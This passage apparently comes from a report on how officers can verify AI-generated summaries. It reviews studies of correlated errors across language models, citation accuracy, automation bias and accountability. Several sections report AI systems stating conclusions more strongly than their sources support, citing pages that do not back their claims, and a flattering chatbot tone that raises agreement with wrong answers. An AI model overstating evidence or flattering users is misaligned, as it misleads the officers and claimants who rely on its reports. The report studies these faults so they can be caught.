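Even a small chance of a shared fault limits what agreement can prove. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models a police line-up in which witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. The model includes a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, in which case witnesses pick him 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and then falls, because a long run of agreement is a sign of a biased line-up. Gunn and colleagues note that ancient Jewish law acquitted a defendant whom the judges condemned unanimously. Similarly, if five office documents give the same figure in the same words, there is good reason to look for a document they all copied.

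### How much checking is worth paying for

A check is worth making if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent:

cost of the check < probability of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss if nobody does

When little is at stake, a check can cost more than it saves. Suppose an AI tool drafts a letter inviting a claimant to a meeting and states which entrance to use. If the entrance is wrong, she rings the office, which costs about £4 in everyone's time. With the error and detection rates from the Bayes example, a check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.95 × £4 = £0.38. The check takes an officer three minutes, which costs £1.50 at £30 an hour, so he should send the letter unchecked.

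Now suppose acting on the claim would end someone's mobility allowance, and wrongly ending it would do £6,000 of harm, counting lost payments and an appeal. Opening the cited letter takes five minutes, costs £2.50 and prevents an expected £570 of harm (0.10 × 0.95 × £6,000).

If the letter confirms the claim, the chance of an error falls to 0.58%. Finding and reading another document takes twenty minutes and costs £10. If that document is independent, it is worth 0.0058 × 0.95 × £6,000, or about £33. If it repeats the letter 60% of the time, it catches 38% of the remaining errors and is worth about £13, and if it always repeats the letter, it is worth nothing.

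After two independent confirmations, another independent check would be worth less than £2, and the officer should stop. If the second confirmation came from the partial copy, another independent check would still be worth about £21, and he should continue. So a checker who discovers that his second source was partly a copy has more checking to do, even with two confirmations on file.

The £6,000 is a guess, and nobody can put an exact price on a night in a cell. Instead of guessing the loss, we can calculate how large it must be to justify a check. If one source has already confirmed a claim, a £10 independent check is worth its cost when the loss from a mistake would exceed about £1,800, and a wrongful arrest surely costs more than that. A fuller calculation would also count the time spent chasing true claims that a check fails to confirm.

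*More, better or different?* (2024) describes a theorem by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding that bears on how to divide effort among checkers, which the rule leaves open. Three independent jurors who are each right 70% of the time reach the correct majority 78% of the time. If two jurors never err and the third is right only 10% of the time, their average accuracy is still 70%, but the majority is always correct. Real checkers make mistakes, but an office with a fixed budget may still do better with two thorough checks than with three hurried ones.

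### The numbers that theory cannot supply

All these results depend on figures that someone has to measure, and the most important is how diligently people check. Suppose an officer opens the source for half the claims and ticks the rest unread, in effect copying the AI. He then confirms 97.5% of true claims and 52.5% of false ones. Of the claims he confirms, 5.6% are false, nearly ten times the 0.58% for a diligent officer.

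The real correlation between sources is just as hard to know. To estimate it, an office has to count how often two checkers miss the same errors in a batch of claims it already knows to be true or false. Even then, the estimate may not hold elsewhere. Pilditch and colleagues point out that shared evidence, direct contact and similar training can all produce the same correlation but behave differently when circumstances change. For example, putting two officers in separate rooms would help if they agree because they talk to each other, but not if they both read the same letter.

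The problem is worse when someone else has already combined the sources. In another example from Pilditch and colleagues, a listener hears only from Danny, who has talked to both of the friends predicting a storm. The listener can't use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount Danny's report unless he already knows how Danny deals with overlapping evidence. An officer reading an AI summary that says "two clinicians confirm" is in the same position until he opens both letters.

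## Tests of whether a second AI model counts as a second source

An officer who doubts a claim in an AI summary can ask another company's model about it in seconds, at almost no cost. How much that model's agreement should raise the officer's confidence depends on how often the two models are wrong about the same things. Researchers can measure this more easily for AI models than for people, because they can give dozens of models the same thousands of questions and compare the mistakes.

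### Shared mistakes

In the largest such test, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if pairs had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

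Models from the same company matched more often, and so did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for an office seeking a second opinion, because it would naturally choose two of the best models. Brand names are also a poor guide to whether two models will match. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

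Shared mistakes are especially harmful when one model marks another's work. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each of several companies to mark other models' answers, instead of marking them against the official answers. Each marker overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

The same team simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model to rank them, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were no doubt poor candidates, so not all of the agreement was error, but one firm's decision about an applicant was not independent of another's.

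When models share mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 four-option questions without internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including many that the vote got wrong.

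The vote did beat the members' average score of about 75%, so an office that doesn't know which model is best for its files might gain something by polling several. It would probably gain more by testing them on a few hundred items with known answers and using the most accurate one.

Some of the hardest Colombian questions concerned a government resolution that the models had not been given, or a 2024 court ruling too recent to be in their training data. Polling more models can't supply a document that none of them was given or trained on.

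### What a panel of models is worth

Kohli tested nine models from seven families (a family is one developer's line of models). Each model read pairs of sentences and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already judged every pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

On the main set of 1,000 sentence pairs, the nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula for the effective number of votes, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other sets, the best single model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

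Agreement between models is a weak reason to skip a check. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 pairs, and 90.9% of those answers were right, whereas Kohli calculates that nine independent voters would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Disagreement is still a useful sign of which claims to check first, because only 63.1% of answers were right when the models were not unanimous.

Rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the options barely changed the correlation, and asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.456. Two models from the same company were only slightly more alike than two from different companies. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

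People seem to be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten human judges are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the set. But the comparison favours people, because the correct answer was defined as whatever most people said. The estimate also draws answers at random from the pool instead of following individuals, so it leaves out any habits of judgment that people might share.

The models in Kohli's study are now out of date, and most of those in Kim's are even older. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes still overlap heavily. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers to a prompt was better. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 items, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three models, from three companies, were equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes. The correlation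 among the leading models on this test hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for differences in item difficulty, which could make any group of models fail together.

The errors of two of the strongest models of late 2026 overlapped even more. *FinGREAT* (2026) tested 44 models on classifying 483 passages from financial documents. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra made 35 errors each, 27 of them on the same passages. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only two or three. These counts imply a correlation of about 0.75, which makes the pair worth 1.1 independent votes. The passages may have been ambiguous, so some shared errors could be defensible readings that the answer key did not allow.

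Studies of other kinds of work also found that models' errors overlap. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports that, in one text-classification task, two models typically both misclassified 52% of the documents that at least one of them got wrong, compared with 13% if their errors had been unrelated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from separate research.

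### Evidence that a second model helps

Nearly all of these tests gave the models a short list of possible answers, so two models that were both wrong had few ways to give different answers. The best evidence that models differ comes from open questions, which allow many more wrong answers.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines wrong answers that a model repeats every time it is asked the question. Asking the same model again can't expose these errors. The researchers asked a model each question 15 more times and looked for cases in which every reply repeated the original mistake. Larger models made fewer errors of other kinds, but about as many of these. Yet a different model, Llama 3.1-70B, made the same error just as consistently on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one.

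That figure may overstate how independent the two models are. Llama could have given the same wrong answer in most of its replies, or a different wrong answer in all of them, without counting towards the 9.6%. It was also about five times as large as Qwen, so it may have known more. Still, an error detector that the researchers trained on a second model's internal activity, as that model read the first one's answers, caught these errors better than a detector trained on the first model alone. But someone using a commercial chatbot can't see that activity and has only the second model's reply.

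*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, gives the clearest case of a panel outperforming its best member. It used seven models with three sets of instructions each, making 21 judges. Each judge read a product description and decided whether it supported a stated detail, contradicted it or left it open. For example, "Silver Finish" in the description of a laptop stand supports the colour silver, contradicts black and leaves the weight open. Over 12,726 products, the majority was right about 95% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge, even though the 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. A panel of three different models was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for a panel of one model given three sets of instructions.

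The true margin may be smaller. The software that generated the test items had given each one a provisional label, and when the panel agreed with that label, as it did for 89% of the products, the researchers accepted it without a human check. An expert who reviewed 400 of these cases disagreed with the label in 12, and the judges had been split on all 12. If the same rate held throughout, the panel's score would fall to about 93%. The best judge's score would fall by the same amount or less, because the scoring had marked it wrong whenever it rightly disagreed with the panel. The expert found no errors in 100 unanimous cases, a much better record than Kohli's unanimous panel had.

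*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest to testing the office's choice between asking the same model again and asking a different one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), and Song planted five errors in each. Two reviews by Claude, each in a new conversation, caught 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 caught 85 (56.7%). Song ran each kind of review three times, and even the worst Claude and GPT pairing (44.7%) caught slightly more errors than the best pairing of two Claude reviews.

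GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the 145 errors for which Song had complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews caught 76 (52%) and the mixed pair caught 82 (57%), a difference that could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better as a reviewer than Claude did on its own work. The mixed pair's mistakes were also not independent. If they had been, the two reviews together would have caught about 64% of the errors.

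The scoring may also have put Claude at a disadvantage. Software matched each finding to a planted error partly by comparing keywords with a description in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English. Only transcribed versions of the Claude reviews survived, so Song could not check whether they matched Claude's original output. Song excluded one run outside the main comparison, in which 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files.

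### Why the results differ

The table compares the four studies that report both a vote and its best member. Manrique and colleagues did not report an error correlation.

| Study | Panel | Task | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority right | Best member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models | Which of two answers is better | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% | About 93% |
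| Manrique and colleagues | 15 models | Questions on Colombian law | – | – | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 7 models, 3 sets of instructions | Whether a text supports a product detail | 0.36 | 2.6 | About 95% | 92.1% |

Kohli's panel and the Amazon panel had almost the same error correlation, but only the Amazon panel clearly beat its best member. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this, since a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the panel makes. The product descriptions often stated the answer plainly, so the other judges could outvote one that misread them. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagreed, and the models tended to err in the same direction on these. In cases where all nine models failed, about half the errors were reports of a contradiction where most people saw none.

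Even the product judges had trouble when a text didn't mention a detail. One wall clock was listed as having no alarm, but its description didn't mention an alarm. The panel marked the detail as supported, although the right answer was that it couldn't be determined. An AI summary stating that a claimant "has no other income", based on a file with no information about income, could mislead a panel in the same way.

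The choice of models matters too, but a more independent panel can be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Combining six leading models with five small ones produced a panel worth 3.8 votes, the most independent they tested on that task. Its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. The small models were independent partly because they made many mistakes that the leading ones did not.

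It also helps if the reviewer has not seen earlier answers. When Claude reviewed a text a second time in the conversation where it had written the text, it caught 23% of the planted errors and raised more false alarms than a single review in a new conversation, which caught 27%. That second review resembles a check by a model that has seen an earlier answer. But hiding earlier answers only prevents copying. Kohli's nine models never saw one another's answers, and their errors still coincided.

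For an office, the most important difference is what the second model reads. Suppose Reyes pastes the sentence about Ms Halloran walking 200 metres into another model without any documents. The model has no information about Ms Halloran, so it can assess only whether the sentence sounds plausible. If he adds the consultant's letter, the model may identify 200 metres as a goal, but it is still only a second reader of the same source. If he gives it the whole file, it may find the physiotherapist's test. The test is then his second source, and the model has only helped him find it.

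None of these experiments tested models on case files like hers. The product study is the closest, because its judges compared a claim with a supplied text, but a product description is much shorter and simpler than a 140-page medical file.

### How often AI citations support the claim

A model that searches the web can also lead its user to a new source, if its links support what it says. Estimates of how often the links do so vary with the system and the marking. Rao and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which the linked pages supported 78% of claims for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search, the lowest and highest results. They also cite a 2026 benchmark on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Onweller and colleagues, who marked strictly, reported 39% to 77% for leading models.

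Onweller and colleagues found that the pages a model linked to supported a smaller share of its claims when it was allowed more calls to its search tools. As the limit rose from two calls to 150, the share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 90% of the links led to working, relevant pages at every limit, so a reader who only glanced at them would not have noticed the decline. Reports with many references may therefore need more checking than reports with few.

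The newest measurement, from October 2026, concerns a subtler fault, which is stating conclusions more strongly than the evidence supports. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined the main conclusions of AI research reports. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another searched them for anything that limited or contradicted it. A model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5, where 3 or more meant materially stronger than the evidence and 4 or more meant severely so. The ranges cover four sets of research questions.

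| System | Conclusions materially too strong | Of all conclusions, severely too strong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

In one example, a report concluded that one method of generating images looked more promising than another. A paper it cited found that people preferred the first method's images, but a table in the same paper showed that method scoring lower on a standard test. A checker who stopped at the first supporting passage would have approved the conclusion, so checking a conclusion also means looking for evidence against it.

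These percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones, because they cover only conclusions, and a conclusion can score badly even when a cited page partly supports it. AI models also did the searching and scoring, so the results may contain errors those models share with the systems they scored.

Models likely overstate in part because they do not read all the pages they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. Singha Roy and colleagues found that working with the full documents can reduce overstatement. But unread pages can't be the whole explanation, since Luna was among the systems that overstated least.

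A claim may have a source even if the link attached to it doesn't support it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that, in the chatbot answers it studied, a substantial share of claims rested on pages that the answer cited elsewhere, and others rested on search results that the answer never cited. Claims that no page supported, which may have come from the model's memory, were less accurate on average. If a link doesn't support a claim, an officer should check the answer's other links before rejecting the claim, and should record the page that supports it instead of the one the AI attached.

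## Experiments on people who check AI output

A good link helps only if the officer opens it and reads the page carefully. Experiments can show how often people do this, and whether having to justify a decision makes them more careful. Psychologists began running such experiments in simulated cockpits decades before chatbots.

### Accountability in the cockpit

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and gave them instructions. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate.

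The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six on average, while students without one missed 0.2. These misses are errors of omission. On another six events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.9 times on average. Following such an instruction is an error of commission. An officer would make an error of omission if an AI summary left out the physiotherapist's test and she never noticed. She would make an error of commission if she accepted the 200-metre claim without opening the letter.

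The students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, so blind faith in it doesn't explain these errors. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability as a remedy in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They told students doing a similar task that they would have to justify their performance, but varied which part of it. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their responses made fewer errors of both kinds. Answering for speed or for tracking the target did not bring the same improvement. An agency that judges its officers by how many files they close each day is holding them accountable for speed rather than accuracy.

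Accountability also helped in a simulated combat task. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when they were held accountable for their performance.

The results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that making some of them accountable had no significant effect on performance. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so having to answer an experimenter's questions may have added little. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects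 of accountability on automation bias*, also linked feeling accountable to lower automation bias. But feeling accountable can't be randomly assigned, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more.

Asking people how accountable they feel may be a poor measure of accountability. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), 40 people played a computer game with an automated partner. Wilkins told half of them to expect an interview afterwards and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts with the partner and got different scores, but their ratings of how ready they were to justify their decisions did not differ significantly.

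### Justifying a decision before and after making it

Research on accountability between people gives a better idea of when accountability works. Wilkins reviews experiments from the 1980s by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which people who expected to justify a judgment gave less weight to what they heard first and thought about the question in more complex ways. Wilkins also summarises a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that the benefits are usually greatest when people learn before deciding that they will be accountable, and when they don't know what their audience thinks.

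Neither condition is guaranteed in an office. An officer may fill in the reason for a decision after making it. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) found that people who had to justify a position they had already committed to mostly looked for arguments in its favour, which the researchers called defensive bolstering. A "reason" box at the bottom of a form could easily encourage the same behaviour.

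Accountability can also make judgments less accurate when people know what their supervisor thinks. In *The social context of accountability*, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. Some expected feedback on their justifications, and others expected a reward for accuracy. Half of the women heard that a supervisor had already rated the interviewer poorly. Accountable raters who heard this gave harsher ratings, and the overall level of their ratings was further from the true scores. If officers know that their managers want them to trust the new summarising tool, having to justify a decision to those managers may make officers less willing to contradict the tool.

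It also matters whether people answer for how they decided or for how things turned out. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, define process accountability as answering for one's efforts with little regard for the result, and outcome accountability as the reverse. Reyes's verification record supports process accountability because it shows how he reached his decision. Holding a reversal on appeal against him would be outcome accountability.

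In early experiments, people made better probability judgments when they had to answer for their procedure, but not when they had to answer only for the outcome (Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, 1996). Results were more mixed in a ten-month forecasting tournament, whose organisers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for process, outcome, both or neither. Forecasters who answered for outcomes were more accurate than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time. But those who answered for process shared their knowledge more effectively, which made observers more accurate. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for process, and shared knowledge more effectively than those who answered only for outcomes.

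Explanations in the tournament were especially useful to other people, which is a point in favour of written reasons. Outcome accountability also depends on someone learning the outcome. Forecasters eventually find out whether an event happened, but an officer who accepts a false claim may never learn of the mistake if nobody appeals.

### Physicians given wrong advice

People with training and professional experience can still be misled by bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately added errors to the recommendations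 for three of the six cases.

Physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of the physicians used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

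Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Part of the gap may come from good advice that one group didn't get. All the physicians had taken the course, and they might have done even worse without that training.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

A single accuracy score can obscure how people reached it. A safeguard may lead people to check more without rejecting more false claims, or to reject more false claims and more true ones as well. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) measured all three behaviors. 308 American adults answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. For each question, they saw an answer from an AI that was right half the time. The researchers varied whether the answer came with an explanation, with links to three real and relevant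 web pages, with both or with neither.

| What came with the AI's answer | Opened a link | Rejected a wrong answer | Rejected a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 22% | 33% |
| Explanation | – | 17% | 22% |
| Links | 28% | 32% | 27% |
| Explanation and links | 24% | 23% | 20% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links alone led people to reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones, though the second change was small enough that it could be due to chance. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the improvement on wrong answers, perhaps because a fluent paragraph made checking feel unnecessary.

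People given only links still accepted 68% of the wrong answers. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and people opened links under wrong answers no more often than under right ones. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. More careful people may have been more likely to open links, so this comparison may overstate how much the links helped. Even 37% is low, given that the pages they opened were probably accurate. However, the questions were unusually hard, since the researchers had picked ones that fewer than half of people could answer unaided.

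People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations visibly contradicted themselves (70%, compared with 83% when the explanations were consistent). One explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, which appeared in only three of the twelve wrong explanations, so those three questions may have differed in other ways.

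The links in that experiment led to good pages. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, also tested bad links, in a randomised experiment with 4,927 Americans who read AI search answers on subjects such as vaccines and gun control. Reference links made people trust the answers more, and broken or invented links did so as much as valid ones. Links therefore seem to reassure people who never open them, though the experiment measured trust and willingness to share, not decisions.

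In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report relying on the AI less, while those who used the AI's explanations tended to report relying on it more. The correlations were small, and people who already distrusted the AI may have turned to the evidence for that reason.

### Answering first, then checking each citation

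One way to keep people from simply adopting the AI's answer is to make them commit to their own first. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, combined this with a compulsory check. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw what an AI tool called CORA had answered and the passages it cited. They had to mark whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

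Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. No group reconsidered the answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

The ratings show where the check worked and where it failed:

- When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, she switched to the right answer in 93 of 121 cases if she thought at least one passage supported it, but in only 17 of 50 if she thought none did.
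- When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, she kept her answer in 23 of 25 cases if she found no support for CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if she thought she had found some.

The physicians wrongly rejected 61 of the 171 corrections that CORA offered them. On 15 occasions they opened a source, read it and marked a passage as supportive, but still replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A passage about the right disease or drug can look like support without settling the question. The 15 mistaken ratings would still help a reviewer, who could go straight to the passage and see what the physician had misread.

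The evidence on resisting wrong answers comes from only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomise how supportive the passages were. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have been more inclined to see support for CORA's. Physicians also rated the passages after learning CORA's answer, which makes this a primed check. The session was meant to last 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes per question.

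Other experiments have varied when people see the AI's answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Neither result shows how often the physicians caught the AI's mistakes. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied this more directly in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals. They tested three designs meant to make people think, one of which asked for a decision before showing the AI's suggestion. As a group, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than explanations did. People also liked them least, which matters to an agency that needs its officers to keep using a procedure.

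### Checking without catching the error

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions after seeing a chatbot's answer to each. The chatbot was wrong on three of the six. Participants could look things up wherever they liked, as people usually can outside a laboratory. They could question the chatbot further, search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

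Although 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, that figure includes people who only sent another message to the same chatbot, and 28% never opened any other source. People who trusted chatbots were more likely to ask the same chatbot again and less likely to open a website. Habit seemed to matter more than the question, as 82 people opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. Participants were no more likely to open these websites when the chatbot was wrong.

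Visiting more websites did not make people more accurate. Yazan and colleagues conclude that many treated a single page agreeing with the chatbot as enough. That is plausible, but the extension recorded only the addresses of pages, not what people read there. Another possible explanation is that some websites repeated the chatbot's errors, because the researchers chose the most common misleading answers in search results as its wrong answers. For example, when the question was which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant diversity, the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela instead of Colombia. A Wikipedia page contained the same mistake, so anyone who opened it had a second source for the wrong answer.

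People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, but this was clear only when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, consulting other tools made no reliable difference, as one would expect if the tools shared its mistakes. Consulting them seems to have kept people from rejecting true answers more than it helped them catch false ones.

The chatbot's tone also affected how often people agreed with wrong answers. Half the participants had a chatbot that used emojis and greeted each question with "Amazing question!" Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of the other participants, whose chatbot had a neutral tone, but their accuracy on those questions was not reliably lower.

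### Rejecting claims that are true

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows that suspicion of AI advice can make decisions worse. Participants received advice from an AI that combined several types of data and was right in 75% of trials. They overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been right in about two thirds of those. They rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, and would have done better by always following the AI.

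The researchers also showed people separate advice for each type of data, explanations, or both. With both, the share of appropriate decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because people followed the AI more often; they got no better at telling good advice from bad.

This trade gets worse as the AI gets more accurate. If an officer rejected claims at the same rates and only 10% of the claims were false, she would reject about six true claims for every false one she rejected. Her rates would probably change with a better tool, but she would still reject some true claims. In a benefits office, those rejections can harm claimants, because a true claim may be the one that entitles someone to an allowance.

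A general warning is an easy way to try to raise suspicion, but it doesn't seem to do much. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review 18 studies and find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Describing where a particular AI tends to fail looks more promising. In one study, such descriptions helped people spot errors in three kinds of task. Reyes's record of his tool's mistake would help the agency write such a description.

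### From half an hour to months of work

Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours, and in many of them the AI was wrong half the time. An officer using a good tool may check dozens of true claims before meeting a false one, which gives her reason to stop checking. People also check more when they are being watched. In a smaller study reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people who thought aloud while using a chatbot opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. The tasks also differed, but an officer working alone is probably more like the online participants.

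*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn from experience when to distrust an AI. Each participant had a series of five conversations with an adviser about reasoning questions. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently right AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time, and the consistently right one did no better, at 38%. Months of practice may teach an officer very little about when to trust an AI unless someone tells her which of its claims turned out to be false.

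An experiment with five conversations is much shorter than a year of working on files. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, since most of the experiments were short. Effort may fade quickly. Participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues sent the chatbot fewer messages as they worked through just six questions, though they kept opening websites at about the same rate. Evidence about months of work has to come from workplaces, such as hospitals where a second nurse must check certain drugs.

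None of these experiments tested a verification record. In the accountability studies, people expected to justify themselves but weren't asked to write down which source they had opened for each claim. Blanchard and colleagues list no intervention that is a written record of a check, and only six of their 18 studies examined verification at all. The physicians who rated CORA's citations came closest to keeping such a record, but all of them did the ratings, so there was no comparison group. Chanda and colleagues include a compulsory check before changing an answer in their list of designs worth testing.

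A direct test would be fairly easy to set up. An agency could plant known errors in AI summaries of old files, then randomly assign some officers to tick a box and others to write down the page and the reason for each important claim. The agency would need to measure how many false claims each group accepted, how many true claims it rejected and how many minutes it spent. Running the test for several months would also show whether officers kept opening the documents or started copying page numbers from the AI's citations.

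## Observation of compulsory second checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them, and both nurses to sign. Children's hospitals have done this for decades, partly because a child's dose depends on weight and is easy to miscalculate. Observing their wards can therefore show how busy staff treat a compulsory check once it has become routine. Because this evidence concerns medicines, it can't show how many AI errors a second officer would catch.

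### What observers saw on nine wards

In 2016, seven observers with nursing or pharmacy training followed nurses at a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney. Over 22 weeks they watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children, and recorded each drug, amount and method on a handheld device. A reviewer who did not know which doses had received a second check then compared these records with the patients' charts to find errors. Several earlier studies had counted errors from incident reports, which miss any error that nobody noticed.

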